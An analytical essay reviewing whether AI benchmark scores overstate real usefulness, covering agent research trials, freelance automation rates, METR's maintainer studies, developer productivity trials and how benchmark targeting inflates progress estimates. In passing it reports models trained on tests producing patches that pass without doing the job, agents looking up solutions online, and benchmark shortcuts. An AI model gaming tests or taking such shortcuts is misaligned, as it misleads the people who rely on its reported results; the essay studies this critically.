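Research is harder to grade with a program, since nobody can write a test for whether a finding is worth publishing. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data no longer resembles what a model was trained on. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with $3,000 of model use, computing for experiments and, in the end, six days. The papers' own authors then graded the results.

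The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The team stepped in only for practical matters, such as a bug in the agent software. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the authors scored one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

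The agents began with ideas much like the authors', then dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unused. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness had much the same problems.

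Unlike METR's study, which had human patches for comparison, this one has no human baseline. The original researchers had worked on their questions for months, so a good researcher with six days might also have failed. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Conference reviewing is notoriously erratic, but another reviewer probably wouldn't have accepted papers with scores this low. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate.

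Kirgis and colleagues contrast their result with projects in which agents beat human experts at goals such as training a small language model faster. In those projects, a program could score each attempt and the agent could keep whatever worked. The contrast fits the idea that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has helped most where results are easy to check, but it could also arise because open-ended research is harder.

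### Two pictures of paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, including architecture, video, 3D design and data analysis. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that it contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

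Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest rates. The last column converts them into projects.

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

News reports in July 2026, including Import AI's *Fables writes GPU kernels; AI automation; and analog computation* (2026), put Fable 5 at 16.1%. The last three models also used a stronger harness than the earlier ones, which accounts for an unknown part of the rise.

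GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from professional occupations, makes models look more capable. The newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 has a rating of 1861 on Artificial Analysis's version of the test, over 100 points above Fable 5. But this rating compares models with each other, so both could rank highly even if most of their work fell short of what a client would pay for. The automation rate compares work with a fixed human standard, and an agent that narrowly misses that standard gets no credit.

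The kinds of work differ too. GDPval's tasks mostly end in office documents, which language models handle much better than video or 3D design. Freelance projects also tend to have several parts, all of which must be good enough. Suppose a project has five parts and a model gets each right 70% of the time, independently of the others. It would complete the whole project 17% of the time (0.7⁵). If it got each part right 50% of the time, it would complete the project 3% of the time. So a sixfold rise in the automation rate can come from a fairly ordinary improvement in each part, and a model that completes 16% of projects can still do a good deal of usable work on the rest.

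Results on *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of professional workflows with checkable results, depend heavily on the scoring rule. On the leaderboard for Snorkel AI's v1.1, the top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, has a pass rate of 45.9% and a score of 77.4%, which presumably includes credit for partly finished tasks. Its pass rate is nearly three times the best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index. Checkable results may partly explain the gap, but the model is also newer and the tasks are different.

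### Work that coding benchmarks leave out

Even if maintainers graded every patch, a benchmark would measure performance only on the kind of work it contains. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) uses reference solutions to examine what 2,487 tasks in five coding benchmarks require. It measures how widely each change is spread through the project, how much code it adds compared with how much it deletes, and how central the affected code is. Central code is complex, changes often, or has many connections to other parts of the program.

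For the balance of additions and deletions, they calculated

novelty = lines added / (lines added + lines deleted)

On one of the three measures, a patch that only adds code scores 1, and one that replaces 50 lines with 50 others scores 0.5. FeatureBench, one of the five benchmarks, scores close to 1 because its builders delete working code and ask the agent to put it back. FeatBench is also meant to test adding features, but it scores lower because its tasks modify existing functions. Every pair of benchmarks differed clearly on at least two of the three measures, including pairs with the same label.

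Most SWE-bench Verified solutions change a single file. In 14,922 runs, six agents tended to succeed on changes that were less spread out and touched less central code. A high score on SWE-bench Verified is therefore a poor guide to how an agent would handle a change that spans a whole system. However, the analysis did not adjust for differences between projects, so it can't show that spread itself made tasks harder.

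Shayanfar and colleagues compared benchmarks with each other, not with a sample of everyday work, but they list what their five collections lack. All the tasks are in Python, and none of the collections covers company code, changes across several repositories, work that depends on internal documents and conversations, or refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Teams have difficulty checking for such omissions themselves, because only two of the seven benchmarks examined in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (2026) report task difficulty.

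*RealSWE* (2026), which is unrelated to the similarly named test of company code, compared the kinds of information in 718 real user requests with those in the problems from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Of the real requests, 64.2% stated only the problem, compared with 2.5% of the benchmark problems. Steps for reproducing a bug appeared in 8.9% of real requests and 66.9% of benchmark problems. An agent trained on long, careful bug reports gets little practice at working out what a user wants from one sentence.

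A short request is less of an obstacle in real use than in a benchmark, however, because real users can answer questions. In the sample behind *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026), 33% of sessions had at least three messages from the user. In these longer sessions, people moved between planning, review, questions about the code and other work. In the paper's pilot, splitting 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks into several steps roughly doubled the agent's costs but did not consistently change its success rate. This is some evidence that conversation alone doesn't make agents fail more often, although the pilot still used the benchmark's tasks and tests.

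### Why a narrow grader leaves a gap anyway

These gaps do not show that anybody trained towards a benchmark. Suppose a model had never practised on anything like SWE-bench. Its patches would still sometimes pass the tests and be hard to read, because the tests don't measure readability. If nearly all unacceptable patches that a grader misses come from what it leaves out, then

acceptance rate = pass rate × share of passing patches that maintainers accept

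The gap in points is the pass rate minus the acceptance rate. Here are three possible successors to a model that passes 40% of tasks, with maintainers accepting 40% of its passing patches:

| | Pass rate | Share of passing patches accepted | Acceptance rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 40% | 16% | 24 points |
| Quality improves too | 70% | 60% | 42% | 28 points |
| Quality keeps pace | 70% | 40% | 28% | 42 points |
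| New passes are worth less | 70% | 25% | 17.5% | 52.5 points |

Training against narrow graders should push models towards the last row, because a clean fix and an ugly one earn the same reward, and some of the extra passes may come from patches that do little more than satisfy the tests. The gap would then widen from one model to the next, but it also widens in the other rows simply because the pass rate is higher. A fall in the share of passing patches that are accepted would therefore be better evidence of targeting than a wider gap in points.

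### Whether the gap is growing

METR measured how the gap changed across models released from mid-2024 to September 2025. Positive numbers in the last column mean the gap was widening.

| Comparison | Average gap (points) | Change per year (points, with standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, corrected | 24.2 | +9.6 (5.5) |
| All five models, uncorrected | 34.9 | +15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that led at release, corrected | 20.6 | +4.1 (12.1) |
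| scikit-learn only, corrected | 18.3 | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only, corrected | 23.3 | +21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only, corrected | 43.1 | +23.7 (10.5) |

METR calls this weak evidence that maintainer acceptance is rising more slowly than benchmark scores. The corrected trend is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and it shrinks by more than half without GPT-5, which wrote lower-quality code than the Claude models. In scikit-learn, the gap appears to have narrowed.

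The share of accepted patches gives less reason to suspect targeting. Together, the first two rows imply that the pass rate rose by about 28 points a year and the uncorrected acceptance rate by about 12.5. Relative to their averages of 58% and 23%, these are increases of roughly 49% and 55% a year, so the two rates grew at about the same relative speed, as in the row where quality keeps pace. The data do not show a fall in the share, but a moderate one is still possible because, with 95 tasks per model, the acceptance trend has a standard error of around 4 points a year.

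*LLMs are not getting better, SQL in Haskell, and maths!* (2026), a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, interprets the same numbers more pessimistically. It sees apparently no trend in mergeable code during 2025, but acknowledges a habit of calling a slight upward trend no trend. METR tested only four models from that year, released within about seven months. The standard error of a trend through those four is about 10 points a year, so the data can hardly distinguish no progress from a rise of 12.5 points.

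The reasons for rejection also give mixed evidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced many more patches that passed the tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but maintainers also found more passing patches that failed to do the basic job. Training against tests could cause this pattern. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, was mostly in code quality, which the tests do not measure.

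Newer models also solve harder tasks, for which an acceptable patch is probably harder to write. This could lower the share of accepted patches even if developers had not targeted the benchmark. METR could remove most of this effect by comparing an old and a new model only on tasks that both solved. It has not published that comparison, or any results for models released after September 2025.

FrontierCode offers an indirect measure for later models. Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on its 100 hardest tasks in June 2026, and Opus 5 scored 53.4% in July, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main*. Cognition revised the test between those two results. The revised version gives zero to runs that unfairly look up solutions online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. That rule can only lower scores, but other changes may have raised them. Opus 5.5 then scored just over a point higher than Opus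 5. Models are evidently getting better at some things that unit tests miss, perhaps because developers now train with graders that cover them. METR suggested in 2025 that AI judges might supply useful rewards for qualities that are hard to test.

The projects in the Remote Labor Index are further from anything a unit test could reward. Human graders judged that Fable 5 completed 38 projects to a professional standard, compared with six for the best agent about eight months earlier. Some of this increase came from the stronger harness, and labs may have trained models on similar projects with AI judges. Even so, the increase is hard to explain if models have improved only at work that a program can check.

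## Developer productivity in trials and company data

Maintainers and graders judge what a model produces by itself, but most programmers use models as tools, so it also matters how much more they get done with one. Early experiments found moderate gains. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, found in a trial of 96 Google engineers that three AI features shortened a complex task by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined trials at three companies with 4,867 developers in total. Developers with access to an AI code-completion assistant finished 26% more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

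In 2025, METR published a trial in which AI slowed developers down. Coding benchmark scores were rising quickly at the time, so the result looked like strong evidence that the scores were inflated.

### METR's trial of early 2025

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they regularly worked on. They had an average of five years' experience on these projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for that task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

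When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The team measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so −50% would mean that tasks took half as long. The result was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The raw averages gave +34%, but slightly harder tasks had landed in the AI group by chance, and the team used the developers' own forecasts to correct for this.

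The developers had forecast that AI would save 24% of their time, while economists and machine learning experts had predicted savings of 39% and 38%. AI instead slowed the developers down, but after the trial they still believed it had saved 20% of their time.

Screen recordings show that when developers used AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but had to write prompts, wait for answers and check the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

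Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers' overoptimism about AI, their deep knowledge of their projects, the projects' size and complexity, unreliable AI output, and the AI's lack of unwritten project knowledge. The first two would slow people down even if every benchmark score were accurate. Developers were free to work without AI, so part of the slowdown came from choosing to use it on tasks where it made them slower.

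The slowdown is, in the paper's words, "some evidence" that AI is less capable in real use than benchmark results may suggest. That is fair, but such a gap could also arise without benchmark-targeted training, since benchmark tasks tend to be self-contained and need little background knowledge. The trial is now mainly of historical interest because the models it tested are several generations old.

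### METR's second trial

METR began a new trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR (2026) published these estimates in February:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
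| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later estimates is clearly different from zero, but the evidence of a change since the first trial is stronger. The estimate for returning developers differs from the first trial's by about 2.3 standard errors, assuming these are the usual 95% intervals and the two trials can be treated as independent. These developers were experienced open-source contributors in both trials, so better tools or more practice with them probably explain much of the improvement.

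METR considers its new data an unreliable guide to the size of the effect. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part for that reason. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours without it.

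In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves 4 of the 20 hours, or 20%. If the developer keeps two of those four tasks out of the trial, the measured saving falls to 2 of 16 hours, or 12.5%. If the developer keeps out all four, the measured saving is zero.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower limit on the true speed-up. It had also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made them less willing to give up AI. Working time was also hard to measure, because people who run several agents at once often do something else while they wait. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and trials in which each person uses AI either always or never.

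### What people say they gain

METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more valuable their work had become because of AI. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. The median answer for speed was higher, at 3 times. Speed can increase more than value because AI lets people do tasks that were previously not worth the time. For example, a researcher may now build an interactive dashboard in ten minutes instead of two days, but this speed-up adds little value if the dashboard hardly matters to the project.

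METR is wary of these numbers. It used a convenience sample, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. It also looked closely at seven respondents who reported at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could examine public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know how wrong the developers in the first trial had been, reported lower gains than any other group.

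The trend in the survey is no more reliable. Respondents put their gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times a year later. The first trial was under way in March 2025, and its developers also thought they were working faster, though AI was slowing them down. The two groups did different work, and the trial included different people from the survey, but the comparison is a good reason not to check benchmark scores against such answers.

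### A company that set out to double its output

Company records don't rely on people's memory, and they cover far more work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by pull requests merged per engineer. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools, so the conditions were unusually favourable.

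The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase might have happened anyway, so the team compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with that of colleagues in the same months. In simplified form, their preferred model is

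log(yᵢₜ) = aᵢ + mₜ + 0.11 · Adoptedᵢₜ + 0.025 · log(1 + Lᵢₜ)

where yᵢₜ is developer *i*'s pull requests in month *t*. The term aᵢ captures lasting differences between developers, and mₜ captures anything that affected everybody that month. Adopted is 1 when the developer is using AI, and L is the number of lines AI had written for that developer up to the previous month. Starting to use AI thus raises output by about 12%. By April 2026, the model's total effect was 0.38, which implies roughly 50,000 AI-written lines per developer and multiplies output by e^0.38, or 1.46.

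The result depends a good deal on the method:

| Comparison | Increase in pull requests |
|---|---|
| Raw average per active developer | 2.09× |
| Each developer over time, with one adjustment for the period after the announcement | 1.72× |
| Each developer over time, with an adjustment for every month (preferred) | 1.46× |
| Only against colleagues who had not yet adopted AI, averaged over time since adoption | 1.14–1.18× |

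The estimates in the last row are not statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these estimates are too low because much of the steep rise in early 2026 is counted as a calendar effect instead of an effect of AI. But developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Part of the apparent benefit of experience may also arise because productive people accumulate AI-written lines faster.

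The number of pull requests was a target, and developers could have raised it by splitting their work into smaller ones. They apparently didn't, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Features and bug fixes also grew faster than pull requests overall, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These checks are good evidence that developers didn't crudely game the number, but they don't measure how useful the added code was.

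The study shows a substantial gain from using AI, but it can't show how much of the gain came from better models, let alone whether those models improved as much as their benchmark scores. This is its most important limitation for the dispute about benchmarks. Three new Claude models came out during the study, but the company's logs do not record which model a developer used. He and colleagues also estimated the effect of the releases on output, but a fake release in August 2025, added as a check, appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

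### From written code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of AI tools: tools that complete code as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that carry out assigned tasks alone. They matched each new user with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately.

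They measured output at several stages, from lines of code to finished releases. A commit is a saved set of related changes.

| Output after adopting all the tools | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Commits | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

The first two generations of AI coding tools raised commits by about 140% but releases by only 30%. The popular summary compares a 180% rise in coding activity with the same 30%, which slightly exaggerates the gap because the 180% includes agents that work alone. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not estimate these agents' effect on releases because the agents cannot release software directly.

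Demirer and colleagues explain it by bottlenecks. Somebody must still review the code, combine it with other people's work and decide when it is ready, and extra code is a poor substitute for that effort. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution. A value of 0 means that no replacement is possible, and the team's estimate is 0.25. A simplified version of their model with one stage and equal weights for code C and human effort H is

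Y = (½ C⁻³ + ½ H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If both inputs start at 1, so does output Y. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output to 1.21, and even an unlimited supply of code raises it only to 1.26. The actual model has several such stages, and the gain shrinks at each one.

The team also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, especially in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them.

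Bottlenecks are a plausible explanation, but the figures are also consistent with benchmark targeting. If model developers had trained their models mainly to pass tests, the models might write code that worked in simple cases but was hard to maintain. Reviewers would then need more time for each change, and releases would lag further behind commits. The researchers could judge software quality only indirectly, from downloads and ratings, so they cannot distinguish a shortage of reviewers from code that needs more review. However, they found that the gains in output tracked the launches of major models, which is some evidence that new models brought practical improvements as well as higher scores.

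The figures also show that the amount of code is a poor measure of productivity. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applies several standard economic models to this report and concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree, and he assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before. That assumption would be much too generous if Anthropic's extra code were like that of the GitHub developers, whose releases rose by 30% while their lines of code rose 17-fold.

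Epoch AI argues that estimates of how long AI-assisted work would have taken by hand give an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI, engineers would have built less or built something different.

### A saturated benchmark with a trial attached

The studies so far compare field results with benchmarks in general, but Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, tested one kind of work both on a benchmark and in the field. Their benchmark, CORE-Bench, gives an agent the code and data from a scientific paper and asks it to reproduce specific results. Scores on its hardest version had come close to 100%, so the team examined the agents' logs, corrected 15 faulty tasks and dealt with 20 that allowed shortcuts. The best agent still scored 100% on the corrected version's 39 tasks, and five others scored 97.4%.

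Nadgir and colleagues worried that developers had adapted their agents to the benchmark, for example by tuning the harness. The choice of harness matters here, since GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in OpenAI's own harness and 51.3% in one built for CORE-Bench.

To see whether high scores carried over, the team assembled 19 tasks, mostly from other fields, including physics and engineering. Twelve agents averaged 94.0% on the main benchmark and 90.8% on the new tasks. This drop of about 3 points is too small to suggest much overfitting, because with only 19 tasks, one more failure lowers an agent's score by about 5 points.

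The new test has two weaknesses. Its tasks have the same structure as the old ones, so it shows that the skill carries over from medicine to physics but not that it carries over to a different kind of work. The team also checked the tasks that agents had failed for errors and removed five of them. Removing broken tasks is sensible, but checking only failures tends to raise the score, because tasks that agents passed by mistake stay in.

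In the trial, five of the paper's authors tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science, sometimes by hand and sometimes with an agent running GPT-5.4. They were randomly assigned which papers to attempt and which method to use. They made 25 attempts with each method, and the manual attempts took 2.11 times as long. The true difference is probably larger, because five manual attempts reached the three-hour limit and none of the attempts with an agent did.

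In 19 of the 25 attempts with an agent, the agent did all the work after a person started it. The measured speed-up may understate the human effort saved, because the measured time included periods when the agent was working and the person could do something else. The result still calls for caution because there were only five participants, they knew when they were using AI and were studying its benefits, and nobody checked the reproduced results against independently verified answers.

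Even so, this is fairly good evidence that agents with near-perfect benchmark scores can be useful in practice. Reproducing a paper's results is also a favourable case, since the job is self-contained and much of it is installing software and running existing code. The study covers recent agents at one point in time, so it doesn't show whether earlier gains on CORE-Bench came with equal gains in usefulness.

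### When coding is only part of the job

Someone might argue that if models were really as good at programming as their scores suggest, programmers who use them would get far more done, so the modest gains in many field studies show that the scores are inflated. The argument ignores everything else that programmers do. If coding takes up a share *p* of a job and becomes *s* times faster while everything else stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

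1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

By Amdahl's law, the speedup of a whole job is limited by the parts that don't get faster. Suppose coding takes 30% of a programmer's time and AI makes it five times faster. Coding then takes 6% of the original time and the other work still takes 70%, so the whole job takes 76% and the programmer works 1.32 times as fast. This gap between 5 and 1.32 would exist even if no benchmark were inflated. If coding took no time at all, the factor would still be only 1.43. The 30% is a reasonable illustration because Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25% to 35% of software development.

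The same calculation shows that productivity figures are a poor way to detect inflated scores. If the scores were misleading and AI really made coding only 2.5 times faster, the whole job would take 82% of the original time instead of 76%. Halving the coding speed-up would therefore change the total by only 6 percentage points, while the interval for METR's returning developers is 47 points wide.

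The formula can explain a small gain but not a loss. A job takes longer with AI only if the AI creates new work. If checking and repairing its code added 30% of the original working time, the job in the example would take 106% of that time. Benchmark targeting could contribute to the extra work, because training a model only to pass tests does not reward code that is easy to check. Field studies that record time spent on corrections therefore reveal more about targeting than those that count finished tasks.

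### Other causes of weak results

The evidence is mixed on whether unfamiliarity with the tools explains the slowdown in METR's first trial. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but they were slowed down about as much as the others, and Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the gain was about 1.5 times after three months and 2 times after nine, a much longer period than most trials cover. Practice may well explain some of that growth, although the models also improved in those months.

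Large, old codebases also reduce the benefit. At the same company, AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% figure is not statistically significant. This fits METR's finding that size and complexity probably contributed to the slowdown. But benchmark targeting may also explain part of the gap. The company's old core is written in Ruby, while its newer projects use TypeScript, Python and Go. If AI developers train models mostly on small changes to popular Python projects, the models may do worse on a large Ruby codebase as a result. The company's figures can't separate the effects of the code's age, its language and the models' training.

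The evidence is stronger that review and coordination are a cause. The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. Pull requests attributed to AI also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, even after adjusting for size.

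Reviewers' lack of time seems a likelier explanation for that delay than worse code, although worse code could account for some of the delay, as the overstatement view would suggest. These pull requests did not go through more rounds of revision, and developers did not reverse a growing share of changes after merging them. But the company had no good measure of long-term maintainability, so its records can rule out a sudden collapse in quality but not a slow decline.

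Other companies may have a similar problem at a later stage. O'Reilly cites figures from CircleCI, which sells software for testing and releasing code. Its customers' automated testing activity rose by 59%, but activity on the main version of the code fell by 7% for the median team. These are a vendor's figures with no control group, so they are weak support.

Adoption also takes time. Company-wide averages include people who rarely use AI, and some developers in the study by He and colleagues never used it. Use of each new model spread over several months, so a company's output in April may depend mostly on models and habits from the previous winter, while the latest benchmark chart shows what a model can do on the day of its release.

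These causes make weak field results poor evidence that scores are inflated, but they do not show that the scores are accurate. A strong field result would not show that either. If a model's score doubled while its real ability rose by only 50%, its users might still work much faster than before.

### A trial that could isolate targeting

A better test would compare two models that score equally on a public benchmark but whose scores fall by different amounts when the tasks are altered. Suppose both solve 75% of the public tasks, but model A solves 72% of the altered ones and model B only 60%. Each time a developer starts a task, a computer chooses one of the models at random. Both run in the same harness at the same speed, and the developer isn't told which model was chosen.

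| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | 75% | 75% |
| Altered version | 72% | 60% |
| Time saved if the public score is the better guide | 20% | 20% |
| Time saved if the altered score is the better guide | 22% | 12% |

The time savings are hypothetical. Large codebases, slow reviewers and lack of practice would affect both models about equally, so they would largely cancel out in the comparison. If developers consistently saved less time with B, or had to correct more of its code, B's public score would have overstated its usefulness relative to A's. The trial would also avoid METR's main difficulty, because nobody would have to work without AI.

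A trial with one pair of models would not be enough, because B might be worse for an unrelated reason, such as explaining its changes badly. With ten or more models, researchers could check whether the size of the drop on altered tasks still predicts usefulness among models with the same public score. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro would make a poor pair, because both lost almost the same share of their scores on those tasks.

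A finding of no difference would be harder to interpret. If the trial measured whole jobs, the work outside coding would hide most of the gap between the models, as in the example of the programmer who spends 30% of their time on code. Researchers should therefore time coding and corrections separately, and have maintainers judge the results without knowing which model produced them.

They would also need many tasks. If timings varied as much as they did among METR's new developers, a trial would need about three times as many tasks as that group completed to have a good chance of detecting a 10% difference in time, and about twelve times as many for a 5% difference. Volunteers would struggle to complete that many, but a large employer's developers could. The company that He and colleagues studied averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so it could run such a comparison within a few months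 if it assigned models at random and recorded which one each developer used.

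## How targeting biases estimates of the rate of progress

A trial like that would measure how much a public score overstates one model's usefulness at one date. Estimates of the rate of progress compare models from different dates, so they are biased only if the overstatement changed between those dates.

### When a bonus distorts a trend

Suppose an index of benchmark scores at time *t* is

S(t) = C(t) + b(t)

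C is general capability, and b is the targeting bonus: the points that come from practice on benchmark-like tasks and do not carry over to other work. The index then rises at the rate

S′(t) = C′(t) + b′(t)

where ′ stands for change per year. Only the growth of the bonus affects the rate. If every model has a bonus of 20 points, the scores are badly inflated but the trend is right. If the index rises by 15 points in a year and 3 of them come from a growing bonus, the true rate is 12 points and the index overstates it by 25%.

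In the following table, true capability rises by 12 points every year.

| Bonus | Measured rise, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Apparent pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | Steady, correct |
| Grows by 3 points every year | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | Steady, too fast |
| Starts to grow in year 3 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 15 | Acceleration |
| Grows in year 3 only | 12 | 12 | 15 | 12 | Acceleration, then slowdown |

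Forecasts depend on the size of the bonus as well as its growth. Suppose a model could automate some job at an index score 60 points above today's. Reaching that score takes four years at 15 points a year and five years at 12. If today's score already includes a bonus of 6 points, true capability must rise 66 points, which takes five and a half years at 12 points a year.

For measures that double at regular intervals, such as METR's time horizon, the same error makes the doubling time look too short. If targeting accounts for a fifth of the growth on a logarithmic scale, a measured doubling time of four months would be five months without it.

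### From index points to algorithmic efficiency

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the extra computing power that would have produced the same gain with older methods. This conversion magnifies the bonus. If a tenfold increase in training compute raises the index by 10 points, a 3-point bonus looks like the effect of using 10^0.3, or about 2, times as much compute. An analyst who doesn't know about the bonus will conclude that training methods have become twice as efficient.

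Suppose developers also used 3.2 times as much compute in the year when the index rose by 15 points, and that this extra compute was worth 5 points. The analyst credits the other 10 points to better methods and reports a tenfold gain in efficiency. Without the 3-point bonus from targeting, 7 points remain and the gain is fivefold. The index overstated progress by 25%, but the efficiency estimate is twice the true figure. The analyst has already subtracted the effect of compute, so the whole bonus is in the smaller remainder.

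Ho and colleagues estimated efficiency in this way, using the capability scale that they had built from 38 benchmarks. With slightly different letters, their equation is

C = k · ln F + q

F is training compute, k is the effect of compute on capability, and q is the quality of the training methods. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, since models within a family share their methods and data and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, q rose by 0.297 units a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

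exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The plausible range is 1 to 50, mostly because the three families give different values of k. The paper's other methods also give different results. Estimating k from all models with known training compute gives 2.7 times a year, while a simple regression on compute and release date gives about 20.

A targeting bonus would mostly end up in q. Models in one family have the same training data and presumably similar bonuses, so k would hardly change. But if the bonus grew from one generation to the next, that growth would look like better methods. Longer reasoning during a test would have the same effect, because F counts only training compute.

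The paper found a 0.12-unit gap between reported and unreported benchmarks, although it could be due to chance. The last column below shows how much a bonus of that size would inflate an efficiency estimate if it all appeared within one year.

| Source of k | k | Published yearly gain (95% interval) | Inflation from a 0.12-unit bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× (2 to 10) | 1.9× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1 to 10) | 1.8× |
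| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7 to 50) | 2.7× |

With the average k, the estimate is inflated almost exactly twofold, so the central estimate of 6 would fall to about 3. If the bonus had built up evenly over three years, the estimate would fall only to 4.6. Uncertainty about k is therefore a bigger problem than a bonus of this size. But data from more model families could reduce that uncertainty, whereas a growing bonus would still bias the estimate upwards however many families researchers used.

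There is a case for including the gains from targeting in estimates of progress. Ho and colleagues count data as part of a training recipe, so a developer who adds thousands of bug-fixing tasks has found a more efficient way to get a model that fixes bugs. The estimate becomes misleading when somebody applies it to research, management or other work that those tasks did not cover.

### Whether targeting explains the speed-up of 2024

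Epoch AI's capability index uses the same method on a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began growing 90% faster in April 2024. *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, also from Epoch AI, gives the rates as about 8 points a year before then and about 15 after.

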